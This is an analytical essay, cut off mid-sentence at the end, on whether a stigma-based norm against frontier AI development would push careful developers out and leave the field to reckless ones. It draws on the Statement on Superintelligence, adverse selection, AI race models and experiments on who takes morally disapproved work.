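# Would a norm against frontier AI development leave the field to the least careful developers?

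## The proposed norm and the objection to it

Frontier AI development is the work of building AI systems more capable than any that already exist. "The frontier" can refer to this work or to the most capable systems at a given time. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They train larger models on more computer chips, look for training methods that get more out of each chip, and improve finished models with further training and tools. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders spoke openly of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

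Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far surpass every human at practically every mental task. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, found no consensus on when anyone will build it, or whether anyone can, though the more aggressive estimates put it in the late 2020s. Several companies are trying to build it. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of a system able to improve itself, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Fear of losing control drives the proposals for a norm. An insider quoted by Axios in September 2026 conceded that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure it pursues the aims its makers intend.

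A norm is a shared expectation that people should not do a certain thing, and those who hold it enforce it by disapproval. Stigma is the loss of standing that people or firms suffer when they do the thing anyway. For example, old friends stop calling a researcher, or good graduates turn down a company's job offers. A state enforces a law with fines or prison, including on people who reject the law's purpose. A treaty binds governments, which must then police the companies on their own soil. A norm has no courts or inspectors to enforce it. A developer who breaks one faces only other people's disapproval and its effects, and people differ a good deal in how much they mind.

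### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 30-word call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement.

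The list of signatories is politically mixed by design. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, described an attempt by the organisers to appeal to Donald Trump's movement. The signatories include Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, also signed. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

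Their employers' best-known leaders did not sign. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who had not. A forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urged Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to sign, so presumably they had not done so either. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, had written to the chief executives of all the major US developers but did not expect them to sign. He told O'Brien that he felt for them because they were "so stuck in this race to the bottom".

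Several of these men had signed weaker statements. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In July 2026, Amodei and more than 1,200 laboratory employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Fortune (2026) described as a request that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Neither statement would require anyone to stop development now. An earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, in March 2023, called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No major company complied, and Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding a competitor at the time.

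The 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition but comes with no draft bill, no test for which projects would count and no enforcement body. The Institute says the Statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. A norm needs this because people who privately disapprove of something will usually keep quiet if they think nobody else disapproves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, signed on this understanding. He read the Statement as condemning only work with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, not work on ordinary AI.

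On that reading, the Statement condemns only part of frontier development, and how much depends on how close superintelligence is. A signatory who thinks it is decades away can keep training larger models, but one who agrees with Wang that it is arriving has to regard the next large model as a possible superintelligence.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to this vagueness. In Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that any concrete version of the ban would be far less pleasant to sign. He doubted that existing research could proceed under a rule of "until proven safe", and he thought worldwide enforcement would need an organisation with alarming powers. Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are much easier to put into practice.

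Public opinion gives the campaigners some support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll that the Institute released with the Statement. In it, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's slogan that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" apparently counts everyone outside that 5% as an opponent. The 64% figure is a better guide to public opinion, though it too comes from a poll by an interested party.

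Tegmark told O'Brien that he wants to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in. Miotti reported in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced American legislation with the same aim. Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI campaigns for such a ban, wants international agreements to follow. People with this plan see the norm as a step towards law. The objection concerns the period before the law arrives, when any restraint depends on disapproval.

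### Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, puts much more weight on the disapproval itself. Since 2023 he has argued that people should treat building AGI or superintelligence as evil, rather than merely risky, and should shun those who do it. At a conference of American national conservatives in Washington in September 2025, he called for a worldwide campaign to ostracise anyone trying to build superintelligence. He rules out violence. He reasons that outsiders can take away the admiration that comes with an AI researcher's job, though not the salary or shares, without waiting for an election or a treaty.

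Miller expects the stigma to spread outward from individual researchers. Those who can earn nearly as much in computer games or cybersecurity would move there once their families and friends thought AI work shameful. Investors who already avoid tobacco or weapons would avoid AI companies too, and a small AI laboratory would taint the whole of the large corporation that owned it. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, legal advice and banking would then start to worry about their own reputations. Legislators would act last and could easily pass a ban, because the public would already have turned against AI development. Miller cites human cloning and chemical weapons as cases in which revulsion preceded prohibition.

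Miller set out a short version in a comment on *We're Not Ready* (2023), an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Miller complained that people worried about AI have a "policy fetish" and assume that only formal regulation can slow a technology. He wrote that a grassroots moral backlash could achieve nearly everything regulation can and would avoid many of its loopholes. Another reader thought the companies were already too powerful for an informal backlash to slow them much. Miller replied that the companies involve a few thousand people in a world of 8 billion, and that almost every successful moral campaign began informally.

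Miller first spoke of stigmatising anyone "associated with" building AGI, a phrase that could include safety researchers and perhaps the makers of self-driving cars. When questioned, he agreed that narrow systems such as self-driving cars are harmless enough and that the stigma should fall on people trying to build superhuman general systems.

His opponents could also use his account to ask what sort of AI researcher would stay in the field. He expects the researchers who are sensitive to social pressure to leave. He has also observed that academic fields under long moral attack, such as behavioural genetics, come to consist of unusually thick-skinned and disagreeable people. He concluded that AI researchers, who are used to being admired, would give way easily.

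### Karnofsky's warning

Karnofsky's essay, which Miller was answering, already contained the objection. Karnofsky takes the danger seriously. In *We're Not Ready* he put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced systems while continuing roughly as they were in 2023. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global, regulation-backed pause on making general-purpose AI more capable and on producing more of the chips that large training runs need. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

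He feared that campaigners would ask for that pause and get a "partial pause". One version was regulation so badly drawn that it worked as an "honor system", in which each developer in effect decides whether to comply. People more worried about the risks might then drop out of AI development altogether, taking their work on safeguards with them, while people less worried raced ahead. He thought the result could be "a still-worse ratio of progress on AI capabilities to progress on protective measures".

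Karnofsky was writing about bad or missing regulation and did not discuss norms, but his argument extends easily to them. One of his partial pauses was the case of no regulation at all, in which worried people hold back although no law requires it, while others carry on. A norm with incomplete support would work the same way. This puts him at odds with Miller, who likes stigma partly because it gives a company's lawyers no statute in which to find a loophole. On Karnofsky's reasoning, a developer who does not care what others think can ignore the stigma without needing a loophole.

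Karnofsky thought incomplete restraint could sometimes help. He thought a US moratorium on training runs beyond the scale of the best models at the time would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at home and no sign yet of enforcement abroad, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat was. But he thought it would be bad to impose a pause through an executive order that was patchily enforced and likely to lapse with the next change of government. He called both judgements guesses.

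The essay and the comments on it contain other early versions of the objection. Karnofsky himself mentioned the possibility that a pause would hold in only some countries and many researchers would move to wherever the work continued. One commenter expected a pause to drive development underground, where rivals who suspected each other of cheating would all feel obliged to carry on. Miller replies to the version about China that a country gains nothing by winning a race off a cliff, so both sides have reason to stop once they see where they are heading. AI companies make a related argument to explain why they stay at the frontier.

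The objection matters most to people who think superintelligence might kill everyone, because a norm that left the work to less careful developers could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

### The argument in four premises

In this argument, a careful developer gives up speed or revenue to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and a reckless one does not. Real companies and researchers fall at various points between the two, so the argument is about developers who are more or less careful.

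The first three premises below imply only that the remaining developers would be worse on average. A smaller or slower field might still do less harm, so the argument needs a fourth premise to reach a conclusion about total risk.

1. **The careful would comply first.** Faced with the same disapproval, more careful developers and researchers would give up frontier work sooner, and in larger proportion, than less careful ones.
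2. **Those who stayed could still advance the frontier.** They would keep enough talent, money and computing power to go on building more capable systems, a point over which Miller and a critic, Micah Zoltu, have argued.
3. **Those who stayed would be markedly more dangerous.** A given advance in their hands would carry a much higher chance of catastrophe than the same advance made by the field as it was before the norm.
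4. **The harm from worse developers would outweigh the gain from slower progress.** Whatever safety the world gained because developers built less, or built it later, would be smaller than the safety it lost because less careful people were doing the building.

**Conclusion.** A norm against frontier AI development would raise the chance of catastrophe.

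## What adverse selection means here, with a worked example

The first three premises together describe adverse selection, in which a change in terms drives out the better participants first and so lowers the average quality of those who remain. The term comes from insurance. An insurer that raises its premiums tends to lose its healthiest customers, who need insurance least, and then pays more in claims per remaining customer.

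### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of how adverse selection can ruin a market, using second-hand cars as the example. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. Buyers cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons sell at the same price, which reflects the average car on offer. Owners of sound cars keep them because that price is too low, while owners of lemons sell because it is more than their cars are worth. The average quality then drops, buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars withdraw as well.

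Akerlof worked out a case in which nobody sells anything. Used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so both could gain from a sale. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, and a buyer values such a car at 0.75, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the average quality drops to 0.375, which a buyer values at about 0.56. Whatever the price, a buyer values the average car on offer at no more than three quarters of that price. If buyers could see the quality of each car, they would buy.

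Akerlof thought the same reasoning explained why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. An insurer could not simply charge older people more, because the healthier ones would then drop out and leave it with sicker customers than it had priced for.

The objection to the norm relies on this theory's account of who leaves first. Everyone in frontier AI would face the same disapproval, much as everyone in a market faces a single price. Those unwilling to bear the disapproval would leave, and according to the objection these would mostly be the careful developers.

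Akerlof's sound cars, though, leave the market because buyers cannot recognise them. A laboratory might leave frontier development even if everybody knows how careful it is, because its staff have come to think the work is wrong or cannot bear what their friends say about it. Akerlof's mathematics does not guarantee that careful laboratories would be more likely to leave for these reasons. The owner of a sound car always loses more by selling at the average price than the owner of a lemon does, but only evidence can show whether careful people mind disapproval more than reckless people do.

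Akerlof listed several institutions that help good sellers stand out, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A norm could do something similar for careful laboratories if critics shunned only developers with poor safety records. A careful laboratory could then protect its reputation by staying careful, and it would have less reason than the others to leave the field. Miller's version makes no such exception, since he wants the stigma to fall on anyone trying to build superhuman general systems.

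Akerlof's worst case is the complete collapse of the market, because people miss out on trades that would have benefited them, but someone who wants nobody to build superintelligence would consider a complete collapse a success. Each departure might make the field look more disreputable and push out the most careful developer remaining, until nobody was left. The objection therefore holds only if the process stops partway, leaving developers who don't much care what others think and can still build the system.

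### The unilateralist's curse, leakage and the race to the bottom

People who discuss restraint in AI often mention three other problems alongside adverse selection. These problems have different causes, and a norm would affect each differently.

The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several agents who each estimate the value of an initiative and go ahead if the estimate is positive. Their errors are random and unbiased. When the true value is negative, one sufficiently optimistic agent is enough to cause the harm. If a typical error is as large as the harm, a single agent will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%.

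Everyone in the unilateralist's curse model means well, and Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the initiative does not depend on who undertakes it. Adverse selection in AI requires the value to depend on the builder, because a reckless one is more likely to lose control. The pessimists' departure also matters a great deal under adverse selection, because they might have built the system first and more safely, whereas under the unilateralist's curse it changes nothing, since they were never going to act.

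Bostrom and colleagues come close to describing adverse selection when they discuss a remedy in which everyone capable of the initiative votes on it. They point out that some people may lack the capability only because they decided long ago that the initiative was a bad idea and stopped working towards it. A vote that excluded them would favour the enthusiasts. A meeting of frontier developers would be skewed in the same way if the most worried developers had already left the field.

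In climate policy, leakage happens when a factory moves from a country that taxes carbon to one that does not, and emits as much as before. In AI, leakage would mean that researchers left a shunned company and did the same work with the same care elsewhere, or that an equally careful rival took over the abandoned project. If leakage were complete, the norm would be useless but harmless. The objection adds that the new builders would be less careful.

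Rivals might also react to a departure by changing their own pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical laboratories that each put 50% of their computing power into making AI more capable. When one cuts that share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35%. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the figures are not forecasts. If one laboratory makes only a small cut, its rivals slow down a little when the prize for leadership is large compared with what each company would be worth anyway, and speed up when the prize is relatively small.

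A race to the bottom can happen without any developer leaving the field. One company tests less so that it can release sooner, and its competitors do the same. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes them ending up in roughly the same positions relative to each other, while all of them invest less in safety than they would have liked. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that competition between the United States and China could weaken both countries' safety rules in the same way.

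Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a catastrophe may not stop such a race. In Tan's model, two rivals both suffer if either one's system causes a disaster. Each faces the disaster whether it deploys first or waits and lets the other deploy, so the harm cancels out when it compares the two options, leaving only the advantage of winning.

A norm could cause adverse selection and still ease a race to the bottom. If fewer competitors remained, each might feel less pressure to cut corners, even if they had been less careful on average than those who left. Which effect is larger depends on quantities that a small example can make explicit.

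### A worked example

Suppose four developers are trying to build a system that will cause a catastrophe if its builder loses control of it. Let *p* be the chance that anyone builds it within ten years, and *r* the chance that its builder then loses control. Two of the developers are careful and have an *r* of 5%, while the other two are reckless and have an *r* of 20%. All four are equally likely to be first, and *p* is 90%. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the numbers only illustrate the argument.

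The average *r* is 12.5%, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.9 × 12.5% = 11.25%.

Now a norm takes hold and both careful developers leave. The average *r* rises to 20%. If *p* stayed at 90%, the risk would rise to 18%. This increase of 6.75 percentage points is the composition effect, the change in risk that comes from which developers remain. But *p* would probably not stay at 90% with half the developers gone. The volume effect is the change in risk that comes from developers building less or building later.

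The norm lowers the risk only if the volume effect is the larger of the two. With *r* at 20%, the risk gets back to 11.25% when *p* is 56.25%, and the norm does good only if *p* falls below that. In general, the norm lowers risk if

new *p* / old *p* < old average *r* / new average *r*

In the example, the right-hand side is 12.5/20, or 0.625, so the norm has to cut the chance that anyone builds the system by more than 37.5% of its old value. If a norm made the average builder twice as dangerous, it would have to cut that chance by more than half.

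Suppose that two of the four developers leave, and that each of the four had the same chance of finishing within ten years, independently of the others. If *p* is 90% with all four, each has a chance of about 44%. With only two left, *p* falls to about 68%, and the risk is 13.7%, which is higher than before. The norm would help only if it also slowed the two who stayed, cutting each one's chance from 44% to below 34%. It might do this by making it harder for them to hire staff or raise money. If the main obstacle is one that all developers share, such as an unsolved scientific problem, their chances are not independent, and losing two of them would lower *p* by less.

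The result is sensitive to the assumptions, which the table changes one at a time. Its last column assumes that developers who leave simply drop out and that the others continue at the same pace with independent chances.

| Case | Average *r*, before and after | Norm helps if *p* falls below | Risk, before and after, if the leavers just drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful developers leave | 12.5%, 20% | 56.25% | 11.25%, 13.7% |
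| The same, but careful developers have an *r* of 15% | 17.5%, 20% | 78.75% | 15.75%, 13.7% |
| Only one careful developer leaves | 12.5%, 15% | 75% | 11.25%, 12.3% |
| Both leave, and the remaining two hurry less, so that their *r* falls to 15% | 12.5%, 15% | 75% | 11.25%, 10.3% |

In the second row, careful developers are only slightly safer than reckless ones. Losing them therefore does little harm, and the norm lowers the risk even if its only effect is to remove them. The objection should then seem weak to anyone who thinks that nobody, however careful, knows how to control a superintelligence. It is strongest for someone who thinks that care makes a large difference and that some laboratories are careful.

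The third and fourth rows have the same break-even point, 75%, but different results. When one careful developer leaves, the other three keep working and *p* falls only to about 82%. When both careful developers leave and the remaining two become more careful in response, *p* falls to 68%, which is below the break-even point.

All these figures also assume that the four developers are equally likely to be first. Losing the careful developers raises the average risk more if they lead the field than if they trail it. If each careful developer had a 35% chance of winning and each reckless one 15%, the original average *r* would be only 9.5%, and *p* would have to fall below 42.75% for the norm to help. If those chances were reversed, *p* would have to fall below only 69.75%.

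### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is what happens after the ten years. A fall in *p* from 90% to 50% may only mean that somebody builds the system in year twelve. Suppose someone will eventually build it either way. The original four developers then carry a total risk of 12.5%. If only the two reckless ones remain and safety knowledge doesn't improve, the total is 20%, however long the delay. Delay helps only if safety improves in the meantime. For example, if the norm created a 50% chance that the system would be built after the ten years, the late builders would need an *r* below 5% to bring the total under 12.5%.

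Gan's model shows the same dependence. Safety research builds knowledge that makes every later, more capable system less dangerous, and in Gan's illustrative numbers a year of it removes nearly two thirds of the danger still ahead. When Gan sets the rate of learning to zero, slowing down only adds months of exposure to systems that are already dangerous, and is no longer worthwhile even if all the laboratories do it together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms, and safety progress matters there in a related way. Firms that are level with each other pause while their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, but race once they are well beyond it.

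This strengthens Karnofsky's warning. He feared that if worried people dropped out of AI development, the field would lose their work on safeguards. If that happened, the norm would delay AI development but also reduce what the world learned during the delay. However, people who leave a company can keep working on safety, and they could do more of it without products to ship. The value of the delay therefore depends partly on where careful people go after they leave.

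The example also favours the objection by assuming that the first system determines the outcome. If a careful developer builds it and keeps control, the danger is over, perhaps because the system helps to make later ones safe or gives its owner the power to stop reckless rivals. Suppose instead that all four developers eventually build a system, and that each independently carries its 5% or 20% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 42%. Without the two careful developers it falls to 36%, because a careful developer who cannot prevent the reckless ones from following only adds to the danger.

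The example also leaves out newcomers, who might enter a market that the careful developers had abandoned. It mostly treats *r* as a fixed trait. The remaining developers change their behaviour only in the last row of the table, where a lower figure is assumed. The economics of racing gives some reasons why *r* might fall in practice.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out one of the earliest mathematical models of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

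A team can therefore gain at most one point by abandoning every precaution. If *µ* is 10, differences in skill usually decide the race, so recklessness gains little. If *µ* is 1, recklessness can make up for a complete lack of skill.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels in which no team would gain by changing its own level while the others kept theirs.

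The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by 1/*µ* points, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. Against that, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case a disaster is now one point more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

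*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, four teams produce a risk of 75% and two teams a risk of 50%.

This is why having fewer competitors can make the remaining teams more careful. A team with three rivals wins only a quarter of the time if it behaves like the others, so it has little to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. A team with one rival wins half the time, so it is much more likely to suffer for cutting a corner.

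The result depends on what teams know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *e* at its maximum of 1.

| What the teams know | Recklessness matters as much as skill (*µ* = 1): four teams, two teams | Skill matters much more (*µ* = 10): four teams, two teams |
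|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Only their own | 80%, 67% | 0.5%, 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 80%, 67% | 18%, 10% |

Risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, much as players who fell behind did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. This is why the middle row shows two teams as more dangerous than four when skill matters most. It is the model's only exception to the rule that fewer teams are safer.

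When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead over the second. A close rival forces it to take risks. With fewer teams, the average gap between the top two is wider, so the leader can be more careful. Frontier AI probably resembles this case more than the others, because companies publish their models' test scores and customers can compare the models themselves, although outsiders can't see what a company hasn't yet released.

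More recent models mostly agree that the risk rises with the number of laboratories. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each laboratory is responsible for only part of the danger but keeps the whole benefit of its own speed, and each additional rival gives it another company to take customers from. Gan first assumes that adding laboratories doesn't change the total danger if they all go at the same pace. When each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, the risk still rises with their number, although individual laboratories may slow down.

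*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which a fixed pool of resources is divided among firms. Dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and makes a disaster more likely if someone reaches AGI. Above a certain number, the firms race even though each expects to be worse off if AGI arrives. A norm that drove firms out could bring the number back below that level. But a departing firm's chips and staff might go to the remaining firms, and in this model more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner.

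It may also matter how completely a careful developer leaves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits depend on how advanced their technology is relative to each other's. Competing firms push the frontier at least as far as a single firm with no advanced rival would. A developer that stops building more capable systems but keeps selling its existing ones is still a competitor, and in this model it can give the remaining firm a reason to go further than it would alone. How far both firms might hold back together depends on what each can observe about the other.

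None of these models includes adverse selection. Armstrong's teams differ in capability but would all make the same trade between safety and victory in the same position, and Gan's laboratories are identical. Removing one therefore reduces the number of competitors without removing an unusually careful one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. A merger would keep careful people in the field, where they might influence the joint project, whereas the objection is that a norm would drive them out.

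The two lines of reasoning can still be roughly combined. In Armstrong's model, with *µ* and *e* both at 1, going from four teams to two reduces the risk by a third when nobody knows any team's capabilities (from 75% to 50%) and by a sixth when capabilities are public (from 80% to 67%). Suppose the risk from the reckless developers in the worked example fell by the same proportions. With a reduction of a third, their *r* would fall from 20% to 13.3%, and the norm would lower the risk if *p* fell below about 84%. With a reduction of a sixth, *r* would fall to 16.7%, and *p* would have to fall below 67.5%. If the two careful developers dropped out, *p* would fall to about 68%, so the norm would lower the risk in the first case and raise it very slightly in the second.

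Whether reckless developers would respond depends on why they are reckless. The teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how dangerous their choices are and accept the danger because they are afraid of losing. Developers like that would take more care once the competitive pressure eased. A developer who is reckless because he does not believe in the danger has no such reason to change, and his *r* would stay at 20% however many of his rivals left the field.

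## Who gives up work that others call wrong

The objection's first premise is that careful people would give up frontier work sooner than careless people facing the same disapproval. Economists have come close to testing this by paying volunteers to do things most of them consider wrong. In 2026, several people at AI companies actually had to decide whether to give up frontier work.

### Who takes the dishonest job

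Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned so much because the public looked down on their professions. If opinion ever softened, he thought, more people would take up the work and the pay would fall. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, put this idea into a model. A worker accepts a job if

*w* − *c* − *θ* × *I* ≥ *u*

Here *w* is the wage, *c* the cost of the effort, *I* how immoral people think the job is, and *u* the value of the worker's best alternative. Workers differ in *θ*, their aversion to doing immoral things. When disapproval raises *I*, workers with a high *θ* drop out, employers have to pay more, and workers with a low *θ* fill the jobs.

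Schneider and colleagues tested whether such work pays more by asking 177 students to rate the morality of 20 Swiss industries and comparing the ratings with wages from the national labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. Industries paid 14.8% more for each standard deviation of extra immorality, after allowing for differences in age, experience, managerial duties and other factors. The researchers had picked the industries themselves, which could have biased the result, so they asked assistants who did not know the research question to pick 50. The premium was then 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from a broader sample of the Swiss public. Tobacco, weapons and moneylending may pay well for other reasons, which survey data can't rule out.

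A laboratory experiment can isolate how a job's morality affects who takes it, because the experimenter changes nothing else about the job. Schneider and colleagues recruited 240 people through two Zurich universities and began with a game in which players could earn more by lying about a die roll, at the expense of another participant and of a UNICEF donation for malaria treatment. The researchers classified the 66 who lied only to their own advantage as less scrupulous.

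Participants then competed in groups of six for jobs advising a client, over 15 rounds. In some groups, the job was to give honest advice. In others, it was to recommend the one option that would cost the client money and cancel a child's malaria treatment, while assuring the client it was the best choice. After each round, everyone saw photographs of the whole group with a record of who had taken the work.

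Almost everybody applied for the honest job. The less scrupulous participants applied for the dishonest job in 91% of rounds, compared with 62% for the others, more than a fifth of whom never applied for it. Dishonest work paid on average 2.58 francs more than honest work, which paid about 3. Employers also filled roughly a quarter fewer of the dishonest jobs, so disapproval reduced the amount of harmful work as well as changing who did it.

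In that experiment, a scrupulous person could do some good by refusing, because the job might then go unfilled. Schneider and colleagues ran another experiment, with 354 people, in which refusing did no good. Each group had four jobs that benefited the National Rifle Association (NRA), the American gun lobby, which was very unpopular with the participants. A worker had to choose a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read, and move money from a gun-safety charity to the NRA. If too few people would do the work for a reasonable wage, a simulated worker did it instead.

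A human worker could give up 0.20 francs of pay to cut the amount that went to the NRA from 0.60 francs to 0.40. The simulated worker never did this, so anyone who cared only about consequences should have wanted the job. They should also have found it just as attractive as the reverse job that other groups had, which moved money from the NRA to the charity and let workers give up the same amount of pay to move more.

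Scrupulous participants applied for the pro-NRA job in 79% of rounds, compared with 97% for less scrupulous participants, and they asked for more money when they did apply. There was no such gap for the mirror-image job. One participant left and gave up the earnings, knowing the final donations would be the same.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid immoral work mainly because they do not want to be involved in it, and much less because of what their involvement would change. This is the best experimental support for the objection. If AI researchers feel the same way, some will leave even when someone else would replace them and they could have made the company's models safer by staying. Karnofsky feared that worried people would take their work on safeguards with them, and researchers who leave for this reason are the most likely to do so.

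The experiment also gives some idea of what an employer loses when scrupulous workers stay away. Scrupulous workers paid to do the more moral thing in 40% of cases, and less scrupulous workers in 16%. Yet workers in the pro-NRA job did so 34% of the time, against 17% in the mirror-image job, which surprised the researchers. One reason may be that the pro-NRA job, the more shameful of the two, paid better, so its workers could more easily afford it. When the researchers controlled for wages, the gap shrank to about 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The pro-NRA job attracted less scrupulous people on average, but they did not behave worse than workers in the mirror-image job.

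Sorting was also far from complete. In both experiments, a less scrupulous participant was about one and a half times as likely as a scrupulous one to be doing the immoral job in a given round. If a norm had that effect on a field divided equally between careful and reckless developers, the reckless would then make up 60% of it. With the figures from the worked example, the average chance of losing control would rise from 12.5% to 14%. The norm would then lower the risk if it cut the chance that anyone builds the system by more than about 11%. If every careful developer left, the cut would have to exceed 37.5%. Zurich students are a poor guide to the ratio among AI developers, but the objection is much weaker if many careful developers stay.

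The experiments also differ from the AI case in that nearly everyone agreed on what was wrong. Only about one participant in nine thought it ethical to shift donations to the NRA. AI researchers do not agree that frontier development is wrong, and even a very scrupulous one has no reason to leave if they expect it to cure diseases. The people most likely to leave are those who are scrupulous and believe that frontier development is dangerous. Schneider and colleagues measured willingness to lie about a die roll, which may have little to do with that belief.

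### "If I do not do it, someone else will"

The replacement argument, that someone else will do the work if you don't, gives a scrupulous person a reason to stay. Tony Blair used it in 2002, when he said that he could stop the defence industry from operating in Britain but that someone else would then supply the arms. If careful AI researchers find the argument convincing, they will stay, and the first premise, that they would leave, fails. The careless will stay too, so the norm will achieve little, but it won't make the field more reckless.

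In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments to find out whether people justify selfish acts by arguing that somebody else would otherwise do them. In their 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that participants did not use this excuse when a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. When there was no such norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. The published version presents the result more tentatively, describing the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

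This evidence is still encouraging for Miller and the other campaigners. Researchers may say today that someone else would do the work anyway, but the evidence suggests that this excuse would appeal to them much less once people generally thought the work wrong.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reported a gloomier result. Earlier experiments had usually let each person make only one trade. In one of these, 46% of people would have a mouse killed for €10 when they decided alone, but 76% would in a market. Later researchers disputed whether the market was responsible, because the difference disappeared when people decided repeatedly, both alone and in a market. Ziegler and colleagues thought the one-trade limit was a more important problem. When each person can trade only once, a refusal usually means one fewer trade, but in most real markets somebody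 else makes the trade instead.

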